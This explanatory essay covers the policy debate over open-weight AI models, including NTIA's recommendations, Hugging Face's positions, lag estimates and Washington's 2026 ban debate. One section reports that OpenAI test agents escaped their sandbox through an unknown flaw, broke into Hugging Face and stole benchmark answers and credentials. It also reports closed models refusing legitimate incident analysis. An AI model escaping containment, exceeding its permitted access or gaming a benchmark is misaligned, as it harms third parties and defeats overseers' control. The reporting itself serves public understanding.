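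The chair then asked how anyone can test an open model before deployment if other people will fine-tune it afterwards. Solaiman replied that developers publish early test results in model cards, that researchers can then examine the model, and that Hugging Face can take weights down from its platform. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model card describes the original model, not the versions other people make from it. She also said that all models on the platform came with a model card, but the company wrote in its filing that documentation was mandatory only above 10,000 downloads.

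Another witness, Adriano Koshiyama of the auditing company Holistic AI, said academics had repeatedly documented racial, gender and age bias in open-source facial recognition models, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them in products. His example weakens the argument for openness based on outside scrutiny, because somebody still has to be responsible for correcting the faults that outsiders find. Koshiyama also said his own audits had generally been much easier with open-source models, because he didn't have to negotiate with a company's developers and IT department.

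### What did NTIA recommend?

NTIA advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for now. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting, possibly by restricting weights, if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

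To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater than the risks from closed models, from other technology (including smaller AI models), and from weights already in circulation. The comparison with existing weights matters because a ban can only prevent the risk that the next release would add.

An appendix to the report gives a hypothetical example of the risk that AI helps more people make a weapon. Officials would track how much training a person still needs when using the model, and how easily they can get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed using materials that no law restricts, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. Because this threshold depends on what people can do with the model, a small model could meet it as easily as a large one.

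The agency acknowledged that under this plan, evidence of a danger may appear only after a model is released. It proposed testing the leading closed models, since open ones tend to reach similar abilities later, and using the gap to prepare. Commenters' estimates of that gap ranged from about six months to a year and a half. Hugging Face had declined to give a general figure. The plan also depended on the government monitoring and responding to these risks, and the agency admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do this for many of them. Trump revoked the order behind the report less than six months after the report came out.

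NTIA cited Hugging Face's comments in at least six endnotes, on topics including how weights spread between users, how openness helps people find bias, and how open models can run on ordinary hardware. The agency also cited Solaiman's gradient paper when discussing levels of openness and the time that research needs during a staged release.

This shows that officials used the material, but not that it decided the outcome. Google, Intel and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, had also described openness as a gradient or spectrum. Many commenters had recommended a marginal risk approach, and the agency quoted its definition of the term from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. The agency didn't adopt Hugging Face's list of conditions.

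NTIA was also more willing to impose requirements. It wanted the government to require audits of some closed models where the government had the authority, and to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. It suggested that if restrictions became necessary, the government could order platforms to keep the restricted weights off their sites. Hugging Face, which writes its own content policy, would then be legally required to exclude those weights.

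### Did the company's position change?

In September 2024, Hugging Face also commented on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance about the misuse of dual-use foundation models. In October, it commented on proposed reporting requirements for advanced models and computing clusters. Its US filings in 2025 and early 2026 included responses on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, technical standards, scientific research and the security of AI agents.

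None of the US consultations listed for 2025 and 2026 was specifically about open weights. The government chose the subjects, so the change doesn't show whether Hugging Face still held all its views from March 2024. The 2024 comments are best read as its position at that date, especially where they depend on what models could do at the time.

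## How does this differ from calls to restrict open weights, and how do the arguments stand in 2026?

Solaiman describes the release options without saying when a developer should rule one out. Other researchers argue that developers should keep the weights of some models private, at least at first, and that governments should be able to require this.

### The case for withholding some weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open-source software has done much more good than harm. They worried that later models might help people build biological weapons or attack essential services, but did not claim that any 2023 model was too dangerous to publish.

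Seger and colleagues point out that developers cannot take back published weights, and that people who hold the weights can remove safeguards or give the model abilities its developer never tested. A safety test of the original model therefore shows little about what people can turn it into, so the researchers want testers to be able to fine-tune a model before its release.

Seger and colleagues also doubt that the usual defence of open-source software applies to AI. Publishing a program's code generally helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find the bugs and users install the fixes. Flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix, and nobody can make the companies that built on the model adopt the fix. In 2023, they predicted that the balance would shift towards attackers as models improved.

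A newer version of the argument concerns who decides whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, and fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, and released it. DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that each developer makes this judgement alone, with no shared standard. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and in high-stakes fields, some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes.

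### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

A ban would stop developers from publishing any weights. None of these authors wants one, and Seger and colleagues call model sharing valuable in most cases. People mostly bring up a ban when accusing others of wanting one. In July 2026 David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

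Seger and colleagues, like Özcan and colleagues, ask for a capability limit that would apply only to models that tests show to be dangerous, whoever made them. Such a limit requires trusted tests and an agreed threshold, and a government can enforce it only on developers under its jurisdiction.

A country limit would restrict models from particular countries, regardless of what the models can do. It might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little to prevent misuse, since criminals could still download the files.

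Evidence for or against one kind of restriction may not apply to another. Small open models are useful to schools and start-ups, which is a good argument against a ban but almost irrelevant to a capability limit. Evidence that a Chinese model helps hackers supports a capability limit, but not a rule that only stops American businesses from using it.

### Where Solaiman and the restrictors agree

Seger and colleagues reproduce Solaiman's gradient in their paper and thank her for her comments. They share her view that "open or closed" is a false choice and, like her, they recommend staged release, gating and evaluation by outsiders.

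The two positions differ mainly over what should happen when an evaluation finds serious risks. Seger and colleagues think developers should then default to another form of release, and that governments should enforce this through liability, licensing or fines where the stakes are high. Solaiman's 2023 paper describes the trade-off and leaves the decision to the developer. Her evidence to the House of Lords also left open the question of legal enforcement.

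They also disagree somewhat about power. Solaiman sees wider access as a way to weaken the dominance of a few companies. Seger and colleagues agree that wider access lets more people build on models, but think it gives the public very little say in AI governance. They suggest citizens' assemblies and changes to how laboratories are run. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Solaiman also treats publication as insufficient in later work on accessibility.

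### How far behind are open models?

Open models are months behind closed ones, so developers and governments have less time to prepare for each new danger than they would if the lag were years.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models (*Open-weight models*).

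That summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used different tests and earlier models than Epoch AI did, so Epoch AI's longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Developers also have unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing systems is probably larger than any of these estimates.

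A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human. For closed models, that task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as an open model available at the same time. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's general figure of four months.

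Open models are already good enough to be useful to attackers. In another experiment, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can use a fix this way to find the flaw while most people are still running the old version.

Closed models are further ahead. OpenAI (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, models such as its GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, are increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, one could do something similar in early 2027. This projection is rough because a lag on one set of tests may not hold on another.

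Both sides can use these numbers. People who favour a capability limit can treat the lag as a warning period, in which officials test closed models, see what open ones will probably be able to do next, and decide what to do before anyone publishes the weights. In 2024, NTIA proposed using the gap to prepare. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time.

Opponents of restrictions argue that they achieve very little when open models lag closed ones by only a short time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open models has made it pointless to debate limiting access to Mythos, Anthropic's powerful closed model. An American rule that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would still leave the world with Kimi, which is 84 days closer to the frontier than Ergo by Raschka's figures.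 This is a good argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against an international limit. A six-month delay may also be worth having if defenders use it to fix weaknesses.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later identified the agents as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well they could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and ran them without the filters it uses for customers.

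The test environment had no direct internet access and could only install software through an intermediary server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers. They broke in with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing. They then stole credentials, moved through several internal clusters and took test solutions from the production database. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces.

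The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Analysing an attack means submitting real attack commands, and the providers' filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kind of analysis did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from going to another company.

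In this case, open weights helped a defender when a closed service would not. Brookings, a think tank, has also published the argument that guardrails in closed models can themselves create security problems. Hugging Face was more careful, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers can also help defenders without publishing weights. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models, but a company has to arrange such access, with the provider's approval, before an attack.

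The case shows much less about whether open weights make attacks more likely. The attackers were closed models whose developer had lowered their safeguards, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent the harm. It did help afterwards, because OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype and cut off its researchers' access. Nobody could have done that with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

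Criminals can also exploit the compliance that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In 2024, Hugging Face listed conditions under which open weights would add risk, including an attack that requires fine-tuning not available through an API. GLM-5.2 apparently needed no fine-tuning for SaferAI's tasks, and the list didn't cover that route to misuse.

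Another of the 2024 conditions was that software can easily recognise malicious content. The filters recognised attack material in July, but they blocked the wrong people. The incident doesn't show whether they would have stopped a determined attacker with a good cover story. On balance, the marginal risk of open weights in cybersecurity looks higher than in 2024, because the models are more capable and the contrast with closed services is sharper. But GLM-5.2 is already in circulation, so a new restriction could only reduce the risk from its successors.

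### Washington considers a ban

The American debate that summer was mostly about restricting models by country of origin. In 2025 officials had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. According to Axios, colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans.

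Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived calls to restrict open weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training its own model on Fable's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

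Hugging Face, Microsoft and Meta were among 25 companies and organisations that signed an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that outside scrutiny finds flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has a longer list of signatories, which includes OpenAI and Google.

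Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals. He called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

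Amodei agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The July intrusion can't settle this, because patching a server is much faster than vaccinating a population. Amodei's own plan would need China to take part, a large gap that he acknowledges.

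The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Anthropic declined to comment. The report could be consistent with Amodei's denial, since a company can oppose a ban on all open weights and still lobby for measures that hurt Chinese developers.

The administration retreated after the industry protested. Its testing framework, settled by early August, is voluntary and covers closed models before release. It explicitly doesn't restrict open models that are already out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By 20 November officials had not restricted any Chinese AI company, but they were considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)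 gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model.

The letter carries the names of organisations, so it is evidence of Hugging Face's position, not Solaiman's. The same is true of Delangue's comment after the intrusion that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The spring 2026 report Solaiman co-wrote for Hugging Face instead links open weights to sovereignty, because governments can adapt a model to local data under their own laws and run it on domestic hardware. The report came out before the July dispute, so it shouldn't be read as her answer to a proposed ban.

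### Does a gradient say when to stop?

One objection to Solaiman's framework is that it doesn't specify when a developer should withhold weights. A company could choose any of the six levels and describe it as a considered position on the gradient. Even in her 2025 talk, Solaiman urged policymakers to ask how wider access changes who can innovate, who gets left out and who is exposed to harm. Those questions are useful, but they don't settle whether a particular model's weights should be released.

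Solaiman set out to describe the options for releasing a model, and her gradient is still useful to someone who has a threshold. If a model fails a test, the developer needs to know what they can offer instead of a download. Seger and colleagues use the gradient in this way. Like Solaiman, they don't provide a numerical threshold, and they leave detailed standards to a later effort involving developers, governments and open-source communities.

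Developers can compare each release with what is already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the baseline rises whenever a more dangerous model is released. Suppose developers accept any model that is up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public. After ten such releases, the danger could be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the original level without anyone breaking the rule. Nobody can measure danger that precisely, but the same problem applies to any test of marginal risk that counts existing weights as part of the baseline. Such a test also needs a fixed limit, which the gradient can't supply.

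### Does it matter that Hugging Face profits?

The other objection is that Hugging Face has a financial interest in open models. Delangue told CNBC that China clearly dominates open models, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*, so a strict country limit would affect much of what Hugging Face distributes. Its agreed sale to Nvidia would also give it an owner that sells chips to people who run models themselves. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, pointed out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

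OpenAI and Google do sell such access, and they signed the letter later. That weakens the suspicion that only companies with no sales at risk support open weights, though signing is easy and doesn't oblige either company to publish its best models.

Solaiman's framework has better support than Hugging Face's policy claims. Seger and colleagues adopted her gradient while arguing for restrictions that could reduce her employer's business, which suggests it is more than a sales argument. The company's commercial interest matters more for claims that nobody has measured well, especially the claim that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face can support that claim with one case, its own experience in July.
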